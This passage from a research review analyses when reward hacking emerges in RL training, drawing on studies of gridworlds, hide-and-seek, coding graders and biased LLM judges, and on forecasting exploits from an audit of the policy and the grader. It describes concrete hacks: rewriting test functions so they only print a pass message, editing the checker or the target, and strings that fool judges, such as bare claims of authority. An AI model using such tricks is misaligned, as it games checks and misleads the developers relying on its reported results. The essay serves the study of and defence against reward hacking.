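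Qiu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from optimising the average reward of many noisy copies of the model. If an exploit works only for a narrow range of weights, nearby copies fail and lower the average. Averaging could also smooth out small valleys. They acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for their explanation. The experiment had only four runs per setting and replaced the whole training algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

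### Language models in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of exploration. It converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. The language model is shown a grid of symbols and chooses a direction, but the prompt doesn't explain the goal or the rewards. Training uses the observed reward, which is a proxy for the true reward, called the hidden reward.

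They used GRPO with groups of four to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four models scored poorly on both rewards. Two of the environments contain specification exploits:

- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut leads through a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The intended behaviour is to avoid the tile in either case. The trained models took the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.
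- In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models quickly found a way to earn reward, and GRPO reinforced it before they had tried the alternatives. A version of GRPO that assigned credit to individual steps didn't solve the problem in Absent Supervisor.

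Çağatan and Zhao also tried to increase exploration directly. In one prompt, they told the model to consider unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but settled on the same shortcut after finding it. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two didn't help either. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 did not eliminate the exploits, while a weight of 0.1 made the model's output incoherent. They conclude that randomness in individual tokens doesn't produce the sustained commitment to a different route that these tasks require.

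The results are convincing evidence that these interventions failed, but exploration may not have been the main obstacle. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route when nobody is watching, so even a policy that had tried every route should still take the shortcut.

In Boat Race, completing laps earns almost the same observed reward as the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without training on the task, averaged an observed reward of 24.07, about two points more than the exploit. Even if the smaller models had sampled a full lap, its advantage would have been small.

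Island Navigation is a better example of an exploration trap. Its observed and hidden rewards are the same, so it contains no specification exploit. The smaller models learned to walk into water, which ended the episode before they lost many points for wandering. Reaching the goal was worth far more, and the largest model learned to do so in one run. The weaker entropy bonus didn't get models out of this trap either.

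Language models can also explore by remembering earlier attempts, without any change to their weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three of the five models cheated. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but almost always used it again afterward. Training on long rollouts with memory could therefore lead models to discover exploits sooner, even at the same sampling temperature.

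### Finding exploits and finding alternatives to them

More exploration can make training find an exploit sooner, but it can also find the intended solution, which would compete with the exploit. For example, raising the temperature from 1 to T changes the ratio between the probabilities of two complete responses from R to roughly R^(1/T). A temperature of 1.5 therefore reduces a ratio of 60 to about 15, whether honest solutions or exploits are more common.

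When the exploit and the honest solution earn the same reward, extra randomness helps whichever is rarer. This is probably the exploit on tasks that the policy already solves well, and it is the honest solution on tasks where the policy nearly always uses the exploit. If the grader gives the exploit a higher reward, finding the honest solution won't be enough to displace the exploit.

Better exploration can also let designers use a safer reward. Ecoffet and colleagues note that designers often add rewards for partial progress when the final goal is hard to reach, and that these rewards are a common cause of reward hacking. A robot rewarded for getting closer to a coffee machine might knock over furniture on the way. With good exploration, the designer could reward only the finished task, which removes one source of exploits. The final reward may still have loopholes, as the scores in *Montezuma's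 Revenge* did.

No study appears to have varied exploration alone and measured how soon training discovers a known exploit. Çağatan and Zhao varied the prompt and the entropy bonus separately, but their models found the exploits so quickly that the experiment could only test whether the models would abandon them. Deng and colleagues found that training recipes with the same starting policy can lead to very different hacking trajectories, but a recipe includes the number of rollouts, the order of tasks and other settings.

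A direct test would use an exploit with a low but measurable propensity and vary only the temperature or the exploration bonus, keeping the starting policy, grader, tasks and number of rollouts fixed. The experimenter would repeat each setting many times and should record the step at which the exploit first appears separately from its onset, because exploration could bring the first sample forward and still slow the spread. Hack rates would have to come from separate evaluations at a single temperature, because sampling at a higher temperature could produce more exploits simply by producing more unusual responses, even if training had reinforced none of them.

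## When exploits appeared in recorded training runs

Published training runs give some evidence of why some exploits took so long to appear. The likely obstacles are low propensity, a plateau, a valley or a lack of capability. A model has a low propensity if it uses an exploit when asked but almost never otherwise, and lacks the capability if it fails even when asked. A plateau is more likely if the policy samples the exploit early but still takes a long time to adopt it. Published runs probably overrepresent those in which an exploit appeared, because researchers have less reason to write up the others.

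### Games and simulators

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

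The post doesn't report when the agent found the lagoon. Circling there scored more than completing the course normally could, so the agent wasn't stuck at a local optimum. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. As in the gridworlds, more exploration wouldn't have led the agent back to the intended behaviour. Each target gives its own reward, so the agent could have gradually learned to circle. To rule out a valley in the reward, we would need to know whether the agent lost points on the way into the lagoon.

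Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, recorded much more about timing. They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 point at each time step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The teams learned a series of strategies and counter-strategies:

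| Strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the forts | 380 million |

In the last strategy, "box surfing", a seeker stands on a box, grabs it and rides it. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the final stage. Surfing is only loosely a specification exploit, because the seekers are still finding the hiders, as the game intends. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) notes a clearer example, in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

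The figure of 380 million episodes overstates the wait for surfing. Until the hiders began locking the ramps, the seekers could take a ramp straight to the fort, so surfing had little to add. The wait from ramp locking to surfing was about 270 million episodes. To surf, a seeker had to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it back. Only the last step earned any reward. The earlier steps probably lost the seekers little, since the hiders were already shut in their fort, so a plateau in reward seems more likely than a valley. The rewards available to the seekers also changed as the hiders learned, so a map of those rewards early in training would have given little reason to expect surfing.

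Batch size affected how far the teams got. Runs with batches of 64,000 and 32,000 short chunks of play needed similar numbers of episodes to reach ramp locking. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never reached it in the allotted episodes. Smaller batches make updates noisier, which may matter more here than the total amount of experience.

Pan and colleagues trained networks of various sizes on imperfect proxy rewards in four simulated environments. In four of the five settings where this led to hacking, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks merged a car onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised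 the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the stopped car never arrived.

These thresholds are parameter counts, which Pan and colleagues varied by two to four orders of magnitude. Each point on their plots comes from a separately trained network, so the sharp changes aren't evidence that an exploit spreads suddenly within one run. In a test on the Atari game *Riverraid*, they varied the length of training instead. With more training, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

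It isn't obvious why stopping a car should require a large network, so the size thresholds may not reflect a lack of capability, though that is the natural explanation. The smaller networks may have been able to represent the exploit without training ever finding it. One way to check would be to train a small network to imitate a large one. If the copy kept the car on the ramp and earned the higher proxy reward, then a small network could represent the exploit and training had failed to find it.

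### Language models that needed a push

In one LeetCode environment, the grader called a test function that the model's program could redefine. Before training, Qwen3-4B redefined it in 0.09% of responses. At 256 rollouts per step, the first attempt should have come after about four steps, but hacking took 80 to 100 steps to become common. Most of the delay therefore came after the first attempt, as we would expect on a plateau. Some early attempts may not have earned the reward, so the initial rate of rewarded attempts may have been even lower than 0.09%.

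Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested how much a model's earlier training affects whether it learns to cheat. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the code that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by changing the target or by making the check always succeed. Of eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

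Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including about 190 hacks (1.2%) that o4-mini had produced without being asked. All the models still had a hack rate near zero after fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

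When the experimenters removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Since the grader, task and model were the same, this is strong evidence that a low propensity to hack had been the obstacle. The example hacks also influenced which exploit the model learned. When fine-tuned with them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no such examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

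Another experiment kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Higher shares generally led to earlier hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hack rate of about 80% at all three levels. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks. The larger set contained about 190, yet the model hacked less than 20% of the time after training on it. The share of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number, but the larger set also contained far more honest solutions, which may have been better able to compete with the hacks as a result.

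Fine-tuning on contaminated data can reduce hacking. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached a hack rate of about 60% without fine-tuning, but levelled off at about 19% after fine-tuning on the set with 5% hacks, presumably because the other 95% taught it to solve more of the problems. Khalifa and colleagues also observed that hacking tended to begin when the true reward stopped improving or started to fall. This is consistent with GRPO giving an exploit its largest advantage where legitimate attempts fail.

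EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports training runs in which models barely found the available exploits. The environment had about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader, and the problem descriptions contained hints about the flaws. The researchers mostly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. They varied the settings and the mix of exploits, and tried giving feedback on first attempts, but hacking grew very slowly unless the prompt asked the model to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacking was buggy code that the flawed graders accepted.

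Fine-tuning experiments help separate a model's capability to find exploits from its propensity to use them unprompted. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

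EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise hacking from one problem to another. The environment may also have made generalisation hard. It had 26 kinds of exploit, so a trick that works on one problem fails on most others, and training on the rest of the batch would tend to suppress it. By contrast, redefining the test function worked on every LeetCode problem, and a model from the same family learned to do it within 100 steps. Varying the mix of exploits didn't solve the problem, but a run with a single exploit would test the environment's role more directly.

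A model may also know about an exploit without using it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reproduced an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The Anthropic team told a model about certain hacks, in training documents or in the prompt, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production environments. The model learned to use the hacks and later misbehaved on unrelated tests. Because the researchers had told the model about the hacks, its success doesn't measure how soon training would have found them unaided.

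Golechha and colleagues trained open models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks, including a command that ends the program before the tests can fail. Afterwards, the models mentioned specific hacks in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. They still very rarely used the hacks without encouragement. During reinforcement learning, both sizes of Olmo, a family of fully open models, learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither size of GPT-OSS did.

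GPT-OSS was capable of hacking, because it learned to do so when the prompt described the hacks, even though the same prompt told it not to use them. Low propensity therefore best explains why it did not learn to hack after exposure to the documents. In EleutherAI's experiment, however, GPT-OSS easily adopted new exploits after exposure to worked examples. Demonstrations may raise propensity more than descriptions do, and susceptibility to hacking should not be treated as a fixed trait of a model family.

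The wording of the prompt also affected timing. Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions, and Olmo-7B learned to hack with all of them, soonest when instructed to hack and latest when instructed not to. Forbidding the exploit delayed it, although forbidding metals had made the planted word "silver" spread faster.

### Biases planted in a judge

The eight runs by Wang and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same policy, Qwen3-4B, and the same training algorithm, and differed only in the task and the planted bias. Their paired thresholds for onset were an average bonus of 0.08 to 0.12 points and use of the shortcut in 15% to 30% of high-scoring responses.

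| Task | What the biased judge rewarded | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Friendly closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical advice | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | A three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
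| Instruction following | Friendly closing phrases | none | not reported |
| Medical advice | A particular format | none | not reported |

The odds ratio measures whether the shortcut tended to accompany good work during the first 60 steps. It is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts with higher ratios appear sooner, because training reinforces them along with the good work. Self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful responses, was by far the slowest to appear.

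The relationship between odds ratio and timing is less reliable than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues repeated the format run on instruction following and the word run on medical advice with smaller and larger bonuses. At both bonus sizes, the format bias had the higher odds ratio but appeared about 180 to 190 steps later than the word bias. The ratio also depends on the time window. With the original bonus, the format bias had a ratio of 0.86 over 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the odds ratio from the effect of how common each shortcut was at the start.

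Friendly closings provide the best evidence for low propensity. They had the earliest onset in medical advice but no onset in instruction following, where they are less natural. Qwen3-4B wrote them in almost 99% of trials when asked, so a lack of capability can't explain the difference.

The format bias was harder for the model, which produced the required structure in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other biases. This exploit also spread unusually slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses regardless of the size of the bonus. The model's limited skill seems to have slowed the spread but not prevented it.

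### Hacking that retreated and returned

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, left the test function open to rewriting in another LeetCode environment, and the hacking that followed declined before it took over. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard problems, with 256 rollouts per step. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, whether the tests were the original ones or the model's own. Both models went through the same phases in all five repeat runs:

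- Until about step 10, many rollouts rewrote the test function. Most of these rewrites contained checks that the model's own program then failed.
- Until about step 25, the models rewrote the tests less often and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, rewriting returned and came to dominate. The new test functions simply printed a message that all the tests had passed.

By the end of training, Phi rewrote the tests to get credit for unsolved problems 99.9% of the time, and Llama did so 78.9% of the time. Test rewriting began to dominate much sooner than in Qwen3-4B's run, probably because Phi and Llama were already doing it often at the first step.

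This is the closest any of the recorded cases comes to a valley, so it matters how much the early rewrites earned. The failed rewrites that Wu and Tang show earned 0.5 points. An honest program that compiles but fails the tests also earns 0.5, and a correct one earns 3.5. If honest attempts succeed with probability h, rewrites succeed with probability r, and everything compiles, the averages are

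honest work: 0.5 + 3h

rewriting: 0.5 + 3r.

Early rewriting therefore earned less reward than honest work only if it succeeded less often. This was probably true on average, because the models moved away from it, but the difference may have been small. Phi solved 15.2% of test problems after training without the loophole. At that rate, honest work averages about 0.96 points, or 0.46 more than a rewrite that always fails. On problems where every honest attempt also failed, a failed rewrite scored no lower than an honest attempt.

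For a valley to exist, early rewrites must earn a lower reward and also be a necessary step towards the successful ones. But a function that only prints a message is simpler than one with several checks, and a model can write it in a single response without practising the harder version first.

The early rewrites may not have been attempts to cheat. In one of Phi's examples from step 5, the task is to decide whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. The model's test expects the answer "False" for "abc" and "abdc", which are one edit apart. A model that habitually adds tests to its code and sometimes gets the expected answer wrong would also write tests like this. If that explains the early rewrites, training first removed an unhelpful habit and only later produced the exploit.

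Simple competition can produce a similar fall and rise without a valley. Suppose that half of the rollouts are honest and average 0.95 points, nearly all the others are failed rewrites that earn 0.5, and 0.1% are print-only rewrites that earn 3.5. Under the multiplicative update, the total share of rewrites falls from 50% to about 38% and then rises towards 100%, while the average reward increases at every step. The share falls at first because the failed rewrites decline while the print-only ones are still too rare to make up for them. GRPO's scaling could make the dip deeper, because it magnifies small differences in reward.

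Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to the scarcity of honest reward, and their experiments support this. On easier problems, Phi kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, still did. Lowering the limit on how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made hacking take over sooner in both models. But weaker competition from honest solutions should speed up the exploit with or without a valley, so these results don't distinguish the two explanations. Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passable output looks like, but they didn't test this separately.

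Counting the print-only rewrites during the first 25 steps would help distinguish the two explanations. If they were already present and growing while the other rewrites declined, competition would be enough to explain the pattern. An experimenter could also give failed rewrites the same reward as the average honest attempt. This should prevent the decline under either explanation, but it should make the takeover happen much earlier only if the early rewrites help the model discover the later ones.

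Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo-32B learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly. They have no explanation for this and suggest that it may just be a fault in the training process. An unstable update seems more likely than a valley of low reward that the model had to cross to reach the exploit, because it had already found the exploit before its reward fell.

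### Sorting the cases

The classifications below are judgements from incomplete evidence, and more than one obstacle may have affected the same run.

| Case | When the exploit appeared | Most likely obstacle | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat (OpenAI) | Not reported | Undecided | Whether entering the lagoon cost points |
| Box surfing (Baker and colleagues) | About 380 million episodes | Plateau | Whether fetching the box lowered the reward |
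| Stopped car on the ramp (Pan and colleagues) | Above a certain network size | Lack of capability | Whether small networks could represent the exploit |
| Redefined tests, Qwen3-4B | 80 to 100 steps | Plateau | How many early attempts earned the reward |
| Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Khalifa and colleagues) | Only after contaminated fine-tuning | Low propensity | How rare the exploit was before fine-tuning |
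| Countdown-Code, Llama-3.1-8B (Khalifa and colleagues) | Never | Undecided | Whether more contaminated data would be enough |
| 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 (EleutherAI) | Very slowly, if at all | Low propensity | Whether having many different exploits slowed learning |
| Anthropic's production environments | After the model received information about the hacks | Undecided | Whether it would have found them unaided |
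| Hacks described in documents, GPT-OSS (Golechha and colleagues) | Never without hints in the prompt | Low propensity | Why Olmo needed no hints |
| Friendly closings, instruction following (Wang and colleagues) | Never | Low propensity | Whether longer training would find them |
| Three-part format, instruction following (Wang and colleagues) | Step 301 | Limited capability | How much of the delay came from rarity |
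| Self-praise (Wang and colleagues) | Steps 460 and 478 | Low propensity or plateau | How common self-praise was at the start |
| Rebound (Wu and Tang) | About step 25 | Plateau with competition; possibly a valley | Whether early rewrites led to the later ones |

Low propensity has the best support, because experimenters changed it directly. Hacking appeared when they added demonstrations or hints, and it stayed near zero when they removed the demonstrations. No case is a confirmed valley. The evidence for plateaus is mostly indirect, since it comes from how long the exploits took to appear and the apparent lack of reward for partial steps.

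None of these studies appears to have used landscape theory to predict an onset in advance, and the terms "plateau" and "valley" mostly redescribe results that were already known. The runs with different bonus sizes allow a rough check of the plateau law, under which the wait is inversely proportional to the extra reward. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 should therefore cut the wait by 70%. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the onset of the word bias in medical advice fell from step 133 to step 70 (47%), and the onset of the format bias in instruction following fell from step 316 to step 262 (17%). The law predicted the direction correctly but greatly overstated the effect, perhaps because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

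## Forecasting from an audit of the policy and the grader

Before training starts, a developer can measure how often the policy produces a given exploit and how often the grader accepts it. Multiplying these rates gives the exploit's exposure, the rate at which it will initially collect reward. Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy adopts first, and roughly when.

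### The steps of an audit

1. List the candidate exploits. Lyu and colleagues took their 14 patterns from two earlier studies of how to fool judges, and chose one string to represent each pattern.
2. Measure the false-positive rate of each exploit. They submitted every string as the answer to 471 mathematics problems, using the same judge settings as in training, and counted how often the judge accepted it.
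3. Measure the propensity of each exploit. They sampled the starting policy 16 times on each of 250 problems. These 4,000 responses are about 5% of what a training run generates.
4. Multiply the two rates to get the exposure.
5. Record the forecast before training, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

In one run, the policy answered with a bare claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted 61% of these. The exposure is 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 1.3%, which is about 3.3 rewarded exploits per step of 256 rollouts. In another 0.59% of responses, the policy claimed that a proof existed without giving one. The judge accepted 90% of these, but at that frequency they would produce only about 1.4 rewarded exploits per step. The claim of authority was therefore forecast to spread first,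 and it did.

The choice of string matters, because a string's false-positive rate can differ from the average for its pattern by up to 67 percentage points.

### Exposure and the first exploit

The original policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all of them would reward fewer than 0.03 such responses per step on average. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the policy's propensity to produce the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced with exploits.

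They set the propensities using a Latin square. They divided the patterns at random into three groups and made three starting policies. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of a policy's fine-tuning examples, depending on its group, and the groups rotated rates so that every pattern had each rate in one of the policies. Without this rotation, the patterns that fooled judges most easily might also have been the most common, and the experiment couldn't have separated the two factors.

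The 36 main runs used seven judges. In the 24 core runs, four judges graded each starting policy on hard and on easy problems. In nine more runs, three held-out judges graded each starting policy on hard problems only, to test whether the findings transferred. The last three runs had no planted exploits.

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

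| Score | Runs in which the top-scoring pattern came first | AUROC, core runs | AUROC, held-out judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 | 0.979 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 | not reported |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | same for every pattern | 0.379 | not reported |
| Expected advantage | 12 of 12 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

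The AUROC is the chance that a pattern the policy exploited scores higher than one it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Exposure does only slightly better than the false-positive rate by this measure, because most comparisons are easy. Only nine of the 336 run-pattern pairs in the core runs led to exploitation, and many of the others involved strings that the judge almost never accepted. Choosing among the patterns a judge does accept is harder, and there exposure leads 12 to 6.

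Predicting exploitation from a grader's ordinary accuracy was worse than guessing. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's own answers, but all three starting policies exploited it on hard problems. The model it was made from had an accuracy of 93.3%, and only one of the three policies exploited it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted a lone opening bracket as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

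Exposure also helped predict whether exploitation would happen at all. In the core runs, no pattern took hold if its exposure was below 1.92 rewards per step. This threshold correctly predicted the outcome in eight of the nine runs with held-out judges.

The onsets of the first exploits fit the line

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure per step).

The slope of −1.03 means that doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. The expected onset is at about step 140 for an exposure of two rewards per step, and just before step 70 for an exposure of four. We would expect a slope near −1 if exploits took hold after a fixed number of rewards, but the actual number of rewards varied between 234 and 804.

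This result also supports the plain plateau law, under which the wait is inversely proportional to propensity. Lyu and colleagues tried another formula in which the wait depends on the logarithm of propensity, as in the multiplicative law. Its rank correlation with onset was 0.73, compared with −0.84 for exposure. The plain law seems to fit better, but 14 onsets are too few to settle the question.

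### Hard problems and expected advantage

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in the set of problems, and in seven of these pairs the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one. On the easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step did not spread.

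Lyu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which gives a success a larger advantage when the rest of the group fails. The advantage for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

Exposure takes no account of this, since it counts rewards without considering how much each one moves the policy. The expected-advantage score corrects for it:

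propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's ordinary outputs that the judge accepts. Consider an exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time. If q₀ is 21%, as on some of the hard problems, the factor multiplying propensity is 0.98. If q₀ is 64%, a typical figure for the easy problems, the factor is −0.06, so training should make the exploit slightly rarer, even though its exposure is the same.

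This score had the highest AUROC, mainly because it gave low rankings to the patterns that stayed flat on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues treat it as a secondary analysis, but it has a better theoretical basis than exposure and needs only one extra measurement. It is probably the better choice for a developer whose tasks vary in difficulty.

### Patches and takeovers

In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by automatically rejecting one pattern. They chose cases where exposure and false-positive rate gave different forecasts. The forecast from exposure was right in three runs, and the forecast from false-positive rate alone was wrong in all four.

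Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which exploit came first, because the policy rarely produced it. Blocking the exploit that came first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another pattern took its place. Patching the most likely exploit therefore helps little if the next one has a similar exposure.

In the run where exposure failed, the predicted pattern had a false-positive rate of 30%, barely above the 26% acceptance rate of ordinary outputs, so the pattern had almost no advantage. The expected-advantage score also failed there, because it was highest for a third pattern.

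Lyu and colleagues also addressed the objection that a quarter of the fine-tuning examples had been exploits. In six runs they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. One pattern in each pair had the higher propensity, and the other had the higher false-positive rate.

| Patterns and their exposures per step | Forecast onset and 90% window | Actual onset | Onset of the second pattern |
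|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority 3.33, claimed proof 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| Claim of authority 3.37, claimed proof 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| Opening bracket 4.33, "Thought process:" 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
| Opening bracket 4.55, "Thought process:" 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Claimed proof 3.23, fake system notice 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
| Claimed proof 3.66, fake system notice 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

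The pattern with the higher exposure came first every time, and every onset fell within its window. But all six onsets came earlier than the fitted line predicted, at 62% to 73% of the forecast step. The windows were also wide, with the upper end about 3.5 times the lower. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose fairly clear cases, training a policy only if its top exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest.

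In three of the six runs, the second pattern later replaced the first. Its initial exposure had been below 1.5 in each case, so an auditor would have rated it unlikely to spread. Takeovers happen because the group's average acceptance rate, which an exploit has to beat, rises during training. It starts at about 20% and approaches 61% once claims of authority make up most of the group. A claimed proof, accepted 90% of the time, still beats that average, while another claim of authority gains almost nothing.

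In all six runs in the study with a later exploit, that exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the first. A higher rate alone wasn't enough for a later exploit to replace the first, because the policy also had to keep producing it. In the first run in the table, the claimed proof had disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the claim of authority was not replaced. Exposure is therefore suited to forecasting the first exploit. To forecast the last one, we'd look for the highest false-positive rate among the patterns the policy keeps producing, but an audit of the starting policy can't determine which those will be.

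All of this evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation share three starting policies, so they aren't 12 independent confirmations. The experimenters planted the exploits, which were known strings that fit in a single short response. No one has yet tested how well exposure forecasts exploits that arise naturally or take several steps.

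Chance may also matter more in other settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed for five of ten random seeds, mostly because the policy learned to return empty answers. A forecast for such a setting should be a probability.

### Zero exploits in 4,000 samples

When an exploit is rare, the most difficult part of the audit is measuring its propensity. Suppose that 4,000 samples contain no examples of it. The highest propensity that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

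(1 − p)^4,000 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.075%. A 300-step run with 256 rollouts per step generates 76,800 rollouts, so the policy could still produce about 58 exploits during the run, even if training never changed it.

Those 58 exploits probably wouldn't be enough for a takeover in this setting. Even if the judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be 0.19 rewards per step, a tenth of the lowest value at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation. Any pattern above that threshold should appear about 30 times in the 4,000 samples, so the audit was large enough to forecast which exploit would come first in these runs, but it couldn't show that an exploit would never appear.

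The same audit gives less assurance about a larger run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models trained mainly for coding and other agent tasks, describes steps of about 25,000 rollouts. At a propensity of 0.075%, each step would contain about 19 exploits. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of exploits in a 76,800-rollout run is below one, an audit by plain sampling would need about 230,000 samples without an exploit, three times as many as the run itself.

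The bound also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same prompts as training. If an exploit works on only one problem in 1,000, an audit with 16 samples from each of 250 problems has a 78% chance of including no problem where it works. Using more problems with fewer samples each would reduce this risk.

Similarly, if the judge rejects a string on all 471 problems, its true false-positive rate on that string could still be as high as about 0.6%. This matters less for a rare exploit, because the exposure is the product of two small rates and is therefore very small.

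### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples by drawing them from a second model, the proposal, that produces the exploit more often. Each exploit then counts in proportion to how likely the original policy was to write it:

estimated propensity = average of [exploit × (probability under the policy / probability under the proposal)],

where "exploit" is 1 if the response is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every response that the policy can.

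Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made each proposal by steering the model towards harmful output with a vector added to its internal activations. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using a twentieth to a tenth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

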